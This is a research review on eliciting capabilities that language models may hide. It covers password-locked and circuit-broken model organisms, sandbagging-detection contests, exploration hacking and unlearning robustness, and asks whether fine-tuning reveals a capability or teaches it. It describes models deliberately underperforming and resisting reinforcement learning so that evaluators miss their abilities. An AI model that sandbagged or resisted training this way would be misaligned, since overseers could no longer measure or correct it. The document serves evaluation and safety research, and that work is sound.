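The standard design is the *password-locked model*, which shows a capability only when a password is in the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design and distinguished between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers representative questions well, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability in question. The capabilities a model possesses in this sense are roughly those that someone could get from the released weights by getting past refusal without training them.

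For programming, they built the lock in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder, an open-weight coding model, on GPT-4's solutions to programming problems. This gave them a strong model.
2. They trained Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong model's answers. Its answers were still poor, but they were real attempts.
3. They went back to the original Deepseek model and trained it on both sets of answers. When the prompt contained the password, the model had to give the strong model's answer, and otherwise the weak model's.

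The password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared before and after each problem. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt had a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish". This presumably kept the model from treating any odd sentence as the password.

The researchers built similar locks for competition mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code, and for academic multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and final testing, so a model couldn't regain its score by memorizing answers.

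### What it takes to open one

Greenblatt and colleagues then took the role of an evaluator who doesn't know the password, and fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers. On tasks that call for a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a worked solution contains far more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize.

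Poor demonstrations were a bigger obstacle than having few of them. When the researchers tuned on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, scores rose above Llama-7B's own but often stayed far below the full level, however many answers they used. They point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3. In those tests, the company tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to bring out weapons-related and hacking capabilities. If a new model is much better than the one that supplies the demonstrations, tests of its tuned copy may underestimate what the new model can do.

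Good demonstrations can also fail to recover the full capability if the model has trouble imitating them. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, tuning on reference explanations left a large performance gap, while tuning on the strong model's own explanations closed it.

Unlocking spread well beyond the training examples. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and a model locked in both mathematics and programming regained much of its ability in one from demonstrations of the other. This held even when each subject had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with. On the multiple-choice questions, the spread varied by subject. Locking also spread, as the model underperformed even on a subject left out of the locking data, and unlocking it there took about as many demonstrations as usual.

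For some tasks, nobody can write a good demonstration, but people can still recognize a right answer. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this with several kinds of reinforcement learning. In the simplest, the locked model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B rarely produces a correct solution, which left few to reinforce. When the locked model produced random text instead of weak answers, there were no good attempts to reinforce. Briefly tuning the model on a few mediocre demonstrations first helped considerably.

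### Tuning models that hid nothing

In a contest run by Taylor and colleagues, a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made them.

One sandbagger, Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on a wide range of tasks. Its password was a string of symbols that the original model had never used. The other, Oak, was also a version of Llama 3.3 70B, but it underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find hidden text in a computer system. Oak's password was an indent of two spaces instead of four in the description of those tools. The other three models had no hidden capabilities. Two had distracting habits, such as using many double negatives, and the third, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that had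 no effect.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It misjudged four of the five. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Once the team could train the models, it caught Cedar but still misjudged three of the five, partly because it ran out of time.

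The training worked better than that score suggests. For each test, the team took one transcript of a Claude model solving a task and trained on it many times. This raised Cedar's score above the one it got with its password. After the contest, the researchers tried the same on Oak, and its capture-the-flag score rose by about 35 percentage points, while the password had raised it by only 13. The training therefore added more than 20 points beyond the ability that the red team had knowingly hidden. Either the transcript taught Oak something about these exercises, or the password didn't bring out everything Oak could do.

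Models that hid nothing also improved. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, which the blue team knew to be harmless, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. These gains may be exaggerated, because the team kept whichever version from each training run scored highest on the test, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Training most clearly taught models a new skill in noughts and crosses. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration, and most models' scores rose to nearly 100%.

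Taylor and colleagues also tested the assumption that unlocking one capability unlocks others. Training Cedar on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning task raised its score on such tasks by 7 points but did not change its capture-the-flag score. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen unlocking spread easily, but they had locked all the subjects they were trying to unlock. A developer that tunes a copy on safe tasks and then tests it on dangerous ones relies on unlocking to spread, and would find no hidden capability in a model like Oak.

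Anti-refusal training did no better. Refusals quickly fell to almost zero, but scores on most of the tests fell too. Two earlier groups had unlocked models this way, and Taylor and colleagues think their results differed partly because the earlier training examples were much closer to the tests. If so, the earlier successes may have come more from showing the models good answers than from stopping them from refusing.

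They also worry about reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each develops its own style of working, and tuning it on another model's demonstrations might disrupt that style. They didn't test this, but *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports relevant data. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model found 71% of the hard-to-spot flaws in a set of code samples. Tuning it on a smaller model's answers to general chat prompts, working included, cut this to 32%. Two training steps on the smaller model's answers to the flaw-finding task itself cut it to 24%. These models had no hidden capability, so the whole drop was damage from the tuning.

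The smaller model was also much worse at the task, so the copy may have picked up its poor reasoning as well as an unfamiliar style. An evaluator could easily miss the damage, because the score on the easy flaws fell only from 98% to 95% after the chat training and to 88% after training on the flaw-finding answers.

### Recovering the capability without changing the weights

Fine-tuning always leaves some doubt about whether the original model had the recovered ability. Steering avoids much of that doubt because it changes the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights alone. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It also introduced a harder target, the *circuit-broken model*, which is a password-locked model trained further so that its internal representations move away from their original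 values when the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that steering failed on the benchmark, while prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden abilities, except in programming, where only fine-tuning worked.

Le and colleagues argue that the steering failed because of how it was done. At each layer, the model's state is a list of numbers, *h*. They average this state over cases where the model answers honestly and over cases where it hides, and take the direction from one average to the other, *v* (scaled to length 1). Earlier steering added a fixed push along such a direction. Reference-grafting instead removes whatever value the state has along *v* and writes in the honest value, *t*:

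*new h = h − (h·v)v + tv*

The difference matters because the lock opens only past a threshold. In one small Qwen model, the value along *v* was −28 when the model was hiding and +68 when it was honest. As the researchers moved the value from one to the other, accuracy stayed flat until about +31, 61% of the way, and then jumped. Setting the value to zero, a common form of steering, leaves it short of the threshold. This recovered about a third of the gap on average, and only 6% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

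Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94–101% of the gap on school-level science questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. Adding random noise to the weights, which some researchers had proposed as an easy way to disrupt sandbagging, recovered at most 3%. In three models that specialize in programming, grafting recovered 92–105% of the gap. It recovered only 39% in a general-purpose model, whose programming with the password also got worse.

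These results are useful for judging siblings because grafting inserts the same value for every question. It can't supply answers, so the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. Grafting also uses the original model's own weights, which avoids the uncertainty about how far a tuned copy has drifted from them.

The drawback is that someone has to know what honest behaviour looks like inside the model. Le and colleagues learned this by running the model with its password. They needed only two to five pairs of examples, and the pairs could come from a harmless subject. A direction found with school science questions brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. Without the password, though, they recovered only about 28% of the gap. The examples also have to come from the same kind of lock. A direction found by prompting a model to underperform recovered roughly nothing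 in a model with a trained lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) studies this problem using four kinds of lock, installed by prompting, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its interventions recovered the hidden capability where its account of the lock predicted they could.

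Grafting worked poorly on circuit-broken models. On those that Le and colleagues built, it recovered −11% of the gap, meaning the score got slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The models still had the ability, since they did almost as well as before when given the password. On one of the benchmark's own circuit-broken models, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let it write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%. Multiple-choice scores for circuit-broken models therefore call for some caution.

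In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of hiding in attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. Using a technique from brain research, they linked heads whose activity rose and fell together across 400 questions, then sorted the heads into communities with many internal links. When they told a model to underperform, those internal links became sparser. This happened in all four models and with all four methods of finding communities, though the changes were small.

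They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and lowered performance by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. A stronger version of the method learns small adjustments to those heads from correct demonstrations. It raised MMLU accuracy from 24% to 71% in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model told to underperform, compared with 68% for fine-tuning the whole model.

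Their results on trained locks are harder to reconcile with the rest of the literature. They used Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, each in a basic version and an "instruct" version with extra training in following instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Password-locked, basic | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, basic | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
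| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Every other group found that fine-tuning opened password locks easily, but Niyigaba and colleagues found that it did far worse than five examples in a prompt. On the instruct model, it stayed below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The prompt results show that the knowledge was easy to elicit, so the problem was probably the tuning. They drew their demonstrations from MMLU questions and compared methods with as few as four of them, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for questions of this type. Results from full fine-tuning also varied widely,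 with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs on the basic password-locked model. To rule out a result like this, a developer that reports fine-tuning a copy on demonstrations would also have to say how many it used, of what kind, and how much the results varied between runs.

### Whether a planted lock resembles a chosen strategy

These results are evidence about real sandbagging only if planted locks resemble it closely enough. There are good reasons to suspect that the locks are easier to undo than real sandbagging would be.

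A password-locked model follows the simple rule of giving good answers when the password is present and imitating a weak model otherwise. A model that chose to underperform might do so for reasons that depend on the situation in complicated ways, and might notice attempts to elicit its abilities and adapt to them. Greenblatt and colleagues add that the abilities hidden in their models may have been unusually easy to elicit, because the answers the models learned to give with the password came from a strong model trained specifically for the task.

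The locks may also be shallow because they come from a short round of fine-tuning at the end. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on a toy task, applying sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some learned the task first and the lock afterwards, and others learned both together from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

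More worryingly, some locks open after almost any training. In two of Greenblatt and colleagues' four main tasks, tuning a locked model on the weak model's bad answers slightly raised the locked model's score. Finke and colleagues' password-locked model improved much more. It reported fewer than 1% of the hard flaws in code before tuning on general chat and 31% afterward, about as many as the unlocked model did after the same tuning. Recovering a capability from a lock that opens this easily is weak evidence that the method would recover one that is harder to unlock.

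Planted locks could also be harder to detect than sandbagging that a model does on its own initiative. Taylor and colleagues note that their models had learned directly when and how to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A present-day model that sandbagged on its own initiative would probably have to work out when to do it and how to avoid looking suspicious, and someone reading its reasoning might notice. In a trial round of their contest, the red team trained a model on the outputs of a model instructed to underperform. The trained model sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team caught it by reading its transcripts.

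Even so, easy locks can expose weak methods. If a method can't recover an ability from a model that only imitates a weaker one, there is little reason to trust it against a model that is trying to hide the ability. By this standard, anti-refusal training on unrelated requests, random noise, tuning on one task to reveal another, and prompting all look unreliable. Prompting barely changed Cedar's performance, while it improved some of the harmless models. Before these experiments, a developer could reasonably have relied on any of these methods.

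The argument is strongest for methods that work by changing the model's behaviour. It is weaker for methods that look for signs of intent, such as asking the model about itself or reading its reasoning, because a trained reflex may not involve any intent. A method's success is also weaker evidence than its failure. Demonstration tuning passed an easy test when a single demonstration unlocked Cedar and Oak, but developers still need harder tests.

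### Resisting elicitation during training

Experiments with password-locked models mostly don't test for exploration hacking, in which a model evades training by never trying a good answer. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the reward.

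Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models couldn't exploit this, because the weak model they imitated was sometimes right. A locked model that solves 5% of its problems would produce about 32 correct solutions in a round of 640 attempts, which is plenty to start from. A model that deliberately gave a correct solution only once in a million attempts would have about a 3% chance of producing one in the 32,000 attempts of a full run.

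Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether a model can resist reinforcement learning by deliberately underperforming. They trained reasoning models to follow strategies for underperforming on biosecurity and AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the ability. It did not return, though the models maintained their performance on related tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless worked examples quickly restored the hidden ability. Monitors could detect the models either by reading their reasoning or by seeing only their actions.

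The researchers had trained these models to resist, so the experiment shows that resistance is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is to arise by itself. Jang and colleagues also examined frontier models with no such training. When these models knew enough about how they were being trained, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back their exploration, and they did so more often when they had picked up the information from their surroundings than when it was in the prompt. Jang and colleagues think that current models mainly lack the inclination to act on such reasoning.

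Worked examples undo the resistance, which is reassuring, but developers use reinforcement learning largely when they have no good examples. When a model is better at a task than any human expert, the only available demonstrations may come from people or models that are worse at it.

Finke and colleagues studied a version of that situation. They built a model that hid the hard flaws it found in code and also resisted training, then tried to recover the hidden ability by tuning the model on answers from the smaller, weaker model. It withstood amounts of tuning that unlocked an ordinary password-locked model. More tuning eventually overcame the resistance, but it also damaged the model. By the time general chat training had succeeded, the model reported 40% of the hard flaws, compared with 71% for the model it was made from, and with further training its output became incoherent. Even an evaluator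 who stopped at the best moment would have been left with an apparently cooperative copy that lacked almost half of the original's ability.

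## Experiments on whether tuning reveals a capability or teaches it

A tuned copy can also do more than the original, because tuning can teach it new skills. In the contest between red and blue teams, even models that were not hiding any ability scored higher after training, and nobody could tell how much of the gain came from what the training taught them.

Researchers need a criterion that doesn't depend on which prompts they tried. A workable one is that a capability counts as *revealed* if it returns after tuning on data that contains no information about the test answers. Suppose a model fails questions about viruses, but answers them correctly after being fine-tuned on articles about football. The articles can't have taught it virology, so the knowledge was already in the weights. If the training examples contain the answers, or material from which the model could work them out, some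 or all of the gain may be *taught*.

The criterion is lopsided. When uninformative tuning restores an ability, the ability was there, but when it doesn't, the model may still be holding back on a narrow set of tasks that the tuning didn't touch. Researchers therefore use several controls:

| Control | Result that suggests revealing | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tune on some facts, test on unrelated ones | The score on the unrelated facts recovers | The facts may overlap more than they seem to |
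| Give the same tuning to a model that lacks the capability | That model gains little | It may be a slower learner |
| Plot the score against the number of examples | The score jumps after a few examples, then levels off | Models can learn simple new skills just as fast |
| Prompt the untouched model, or sample it many times | It already succeeds occasionally | Some successes are lucky guesses |

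### Training on some facts and testing on others

The first control comes from research on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether the knowledge is removed or just becomes hard to reach. Under their strict definition, a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the weights would have come out the same, apart from chance, if the right answer had been 1949.

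Nobody can run that comparison directly, so they used a substitute. They collected independent facts, such as the years of separate twentieth-century events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on questions about 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Knowing one of these facts is almost no help in guessing another, so any recovery on the 157 had to come from what was still in the weights.

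Retraining brought back most of the unlearned knowledge. For knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, at settings that removed little of the model's other knowledge. Retraining the original too was a good choice because it cancels out any benefit that both models got from practice with multiple-choice questions.

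The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that has forgotten everything still gets 25% on four-option questions by guessing. If the original scored 60%, such a model would have a "recovery rate" of 42%. A model at 88% of the original's accuracy would score about 53%, recovering 79% of the original's margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

The method also depends on the two sets of facts being independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. The model scored 31.2% on the held-out people. That score was the best from many training settings and had a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so little or nothing had leaked from one set to the other. Independence is less certain for real subjects. Deeb and Roger had to filter an existing set of questions about hazardous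 knowledge to remove those that tested skills or relied on the same piece of information as other questions.

Surprisingly, when the researchers taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, recovery rates stayed below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Knowledge learned in a short final round of training may be easier to delete than knowledge from pretraining. If so, experiments that plant knowledge by fine-tuning and then delete it could make deletion look more reliable than it would be for a real model.

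They also tried a harder case, in which the model hid some people's birthdays while still reporting others. They trained the first half of the model's layers to store the birthdays and only the second half to hide them, so the model must still have contained them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Retraining might not recover the rest if a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, so a failure to recover facts doesn't prove that they are gone.

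Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, ran a test closer to the football example. Training on unrelated data almost completely restored what two unlearning methods had suppressed. Even without training, putting five examples in the prompt or rewording the question in simple ways could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Later methods have lasted only a little longer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that the most resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside teams attack them.

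These experiments work for facts, but many dangerous capabilities are skills. Deeb and Roger point out that coding is hard to divide into two halves that share no information, because practice with one program helps with the next. The same is presumably true of troubleshooting an experiment or breaking into a server.

### Giving the same training to a model that never knew

To test skills, and to check results about facts, researchers can tune a second model that they know lacks the capability. If it improves as much as the first model, the tuning taught the capability rather than revealing it.

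Such models are rare, because large models are trained on nearly all available text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made some by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data. For others, they first filtered out documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 typical of research relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models were otherwise nearly identical and did about equally well on general tests.

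They measured the missing knowledge with a public set of biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects. They dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could pick the right answer from the options alone. On the rest, the ordinary model scored about 43% and the filtered ones about 34–35%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the ordinary model scored 36% and the most strictly filtered one 24%, which is no better than guessing.

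They then fine-tuned several models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. In models that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking to suppress it, the knowledge quickly returned. The scores of the filtered models, which had never learned the biology, didn't change. Fine-tuning on unrelated text therefore distinguished suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge, as the criterion requires of a good test.

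Supplying the knowledge took far more tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtering withstood this for more than ten times as long as earlier defences had. The tuning still took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so teaching a capability needn't be expensive, though an attacker might lack the papers.

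In another experiment, they isolated the effect of practice with the test format by training the ordinary model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained the listed terms. Both gained about two points, with the ordinary model rising from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap of about ten points remained, so the filtered model had scored lower because it lacked the knowledge, not because it was unfamiliar with the format.

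An evaluator could use an ignorant model in the same way to correct a sibling's score. If tuning raises the sibling by 20 points and the ignorant model by 5, about 5 of the sibling's 20 points probably come from what the tuning taught or from familiarity with the test. This correction is likely to be too small, because a model that already knows some chemistry probably learns more from tuning on it than a model that knows none, as people do from a lecture. The filtered models allow a nearly fair comparison because they differ from the ordinary model in little besides the missing knowledge. A company with a frontier model is unlikely to train a second one from scratch as a control, and would have to use an older or smaller model that learns more slowly.

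One of their failed experiments shows how the criterion can mislead. To try to make the filtered models more resistant, the researchers trained them on versions of the biology papers that another model had rewritten to be false. Scores on the biology questions often went up. False papers can't teach true facts, and the filtering had kept most of the true ones out, so the training had probably neither taught nor revealed much knowledge. The researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. An evaluator who applied the criterion mechanically would have concluded that the training had revealed hidden knowledge. A higher multiple-choice score therefore isn't enough to show hidden knowledge, and evaluators should check whether the gain remains when the model can't see the answer options.

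### How many examples it takes

Revealing an ability should take few examples, since they only have to tell the model which of its abilities to use, while teaching one should take more. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurement. If a model gives the right answer probability *p*, its surprise at that answer is −log₂ *p* bits. Four equally likely options cost 2 bits, for example, and near-certainty costs almost nothing. The excess description length, or EDL, of a training run with *n* examples is:

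*EDL = total surprise at the training answers, each measured just before the model trains on it − n × the finished model's average surprise at new examples*

The result is the amount of information the model absorbed from the training data that also helps it with new cases.

Suppose two models start at 2 bits per question and finish, after 100 examples, at 0.2. The first drops to 0.2 after five examples and stays there. Its total is 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2 = 29 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 leaves 9. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, averaging 1.1 bits. Its total is 110 bits, and subtracting the same 20 leaves 90. The scores before and after training are identical for the two models, even though the second took in ten times as much information.

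If the training answers are random, the EDL is about 0 however long the training lasts, because the model can memorize the answers but that doesn't help it with new questions.

A single example can help a great deal if the model is only unsure what the task is. "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of answer is wanted. Many more examples are needed when a task depends on 100 separate facts and each example contains one of them at random. On average, it takes about 520 examples for all the facts to appear. Donoway and colleagues offer these cases as simplified illustrations, and a real task will usually mix the two.

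Another version of the experiment limits what training can change instead of how much data it uses. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, a hundred of them hold at most 200 bytes, which is far too little for a body of expert knowledge.

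Still, learning speed is only supporting evidence that a model already had a capability. Most models in the red and blue teams' contest learned to win at noughts and crosses by copying one demonstration, while some password-locked models needed a few hundred multiple-choice questions before they showed knowledge that they certainly had. Fast learning is the strongest evidence when the examples clearly contain less than the test requires.

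### Sampling the original many times

The last control is to give the original model more attempts without changing its weights. The usual statistic is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. It is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the problems, where *p* is again the chance of success in one attempt.

In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the original model solves 20 problems 90% of the time, another 40 problems 2% of the time, and the remaining 40 never. Tuning raises the success rate on the second group from 2% to 60% and changes nothing else.

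| Attempts allowed (*k*) | Original, pass@k | Tuned copy, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 42% |
| 10 | 27% | 60% |
| 100 | 55% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% |

The tuned copy scores more than twice as high on a single attempt, but it can't solve any problem that the original can't. If tuning had also given the copy an even chance on 20 of the 40 impossible problems, its pass@1000 would have risen to 80% while the original's stayed at 60%. If the gap between their scores closes as *k* grows, that suggests tuning made existing solutions more likely, while a lasting gap suggests it added new ones.

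Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison on models trained to reason through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images, mostly using Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter original solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 gradually fell. Training had made the model favor solutions that earned rewards and lose some rarer ones.

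Lucky guesses could explain the originals' success, because a wrong derivation sometimes ends in the right number. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, too few problems to conclude much. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because the answer has to pass a series of tests.

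The distillation result is more troubling for evaluators. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of a much stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, scored clearly higher than its original at every *k*. Training on a stronger model's worked answers can therefore add solutions that the original wouldn't reach. Demonstration tuning is this kind of training whenever the demonstrator is better than the model under test. Good demonstrations are also the best way to unlock a password-locked model, so tuning on them is among the methods most likely to overstate a model's ability, even though it is the least likely to understate it.

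Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do the same. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles after much longer training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These gains don't establish that the model learned new capabilities, since scores would also rise if training only made rare solutions common. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training combines steps the model could already do into long chains of reasoning that it couldn't produce before. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found no such gain in a small test. They took 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once, and most of them within four attempts.

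*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that each side is right about models with different starting points. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to it. The test required sequences of two to four operations that used both. Some models had practised the operations only separately, while others had also seen 100 or 300 examples of combinations. All then received the same reinforcement learning.

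| Model and earlier training | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma, separate operations only | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Qwen3, plus 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3, plus 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the first row, the model learned nothing from reinforcement learning because it never produced a correct sequence to reward. In the third, pass@64 rose by 30 points, so the model learned to solve problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. In the last, where the model could already solve most problems, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable.

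Gemma had a tiny chance of success before any reinforcement learning, though it seems to have gone from no ability to a good deal of it. Qu found that, before this training, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. No number of failures can rule out a chance that small. After 64 failed attempts at a problem, a success rate of up to 4.6% is still compatible with the data at the usual 95% level, and after 1,000 the limit is 0.3%. A finding that the original model can't do something therefore applies only to the number of attempts it was given.

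Studies of models' internals also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning-related features (patterns of internal activity) that were absent early in training but present at the end, and presents them as new abilities. That interpretation seems premature, because an inactive feature could belong to an ability the model already has. A password-locked model's hidden ability, for example, is also inactive until the password appears.

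Short reinforcement learning on problems that a model sometimes solves seems mostly to reveal existing capabilities. When the model almost never produces a full solution, the same training can add abilities that no realistic amount of sampling would have found. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them much smaller, and companies train their best models for far longer than in these experiments. To tell whether tuning revealed a capability or taught it, an evaluator has to compare the pass@k curves of the fine-tuned copy and the original.

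For dangerous tasks, that comparison is seriously limited when the original model always fails. The model may be incapable, or it may be consistently refusing or sandbagging, and more samples won't show which. Occasional success is much better evidence than consistent failure, because success is hard to fake.

Pass@k also doesn't measure whether a user can pick out the right answer, though some tasks don't require this. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which taking the most common of many answers from the original model often matched the best result of reinforcement learning. Where this works, a novice could get the trained model's accuracy from the original model without being able to recognise a correct answer. The method requires short answers, so that matching ones can be counted, which rules out most laboratory protocols.

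### Output formats and tool routines

Some gains from tuning are hard to classify as either revealing a capability or teaching one. Du and colleagues graded a small Qwen model on mathematics both strictly, requiring the right answer inside a particular pair of markers, and leniently, requiring only the right answer. A short run of reinforcement learning raised the strict score from 5% to 17.5%, and the share of responses with the markers from 9% to 53%. The lenient score changed much less, so most of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from learning where to put the answer.

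They could reproduce this without training the model, by taking the internal features that training had strengthened and adding them to the original model's activity as it ran, which raised the strict score to 19%. Later training brought a smaller but real improvement, with another 2,000 steps raising the lenient score from 30% to 41%, by which point 98% of the responses had the markers. A developer who compared only the first and last strict scores would have seen accuracy rise from 5% to 41%, and could have credited training with teaching far more mathematics than it did.

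Nobody could have guessed the markers, so the training did give the model new information, but that information was about the grader. The same goes for the exact syntax an agent must use in its commands. Whether the gain belongs in an estimate of the original model's capability depends on which of the three quantities the developer wants.

If the question is what someone could get from the original weights without training them, a gain from learning the format usually counts as revealed. A person can read an answer that lacks its markers, or explain the syntax in the prompt. A simple test is to put the training examples into the original model's prompt. If 20 transcripts of harmless file searches raise the score as much in the prompt as they do in training, anyone with those transcripts can already use the ability. The transcripts should show only how to operate the tool, because transcripts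 of someone breaking into a server would contain some of the skill that the test is meant to measure.

What ordinary users can do with the safeguards on depends more on the product than on the model. Skill with a command line doesn't help people who have only a chat window, but it matters a good deal if the company also sells an agent with command-line access. Whether tuning reveals a capability or teaches it hardly matters for assessing what an attacker could train the weights to do, because the attacker can teach the format along with everything else.

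Longer routines are harder to classify than formats because an agent may have to plan, act, read an error message and try again. In a simple example, Qu's Qwen3 model, trained only on the separate operations, never solved a combined problem in 64 attempts, but a hundred worked combinations taught it to solve some. Under the pass@k test, this counts as teaching. Yet before seeing those examples, the model performed each operation almost perfectly when asked for it alone. A person or a short program could have got nearly every problem right by requesting one operation at a time and copying each result into the next request.

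Missing knowledge can work the same way. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. If the deployed model can search the web, a fine-tuned copy that has learned such facts may therefore overstate its capabilities by less than a test without search would suggest. This result doesn't measure how much the user gains, because someone who can find the right passage could often have read it without the model.

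## Direct comparisons of helpful-only copies with their originals

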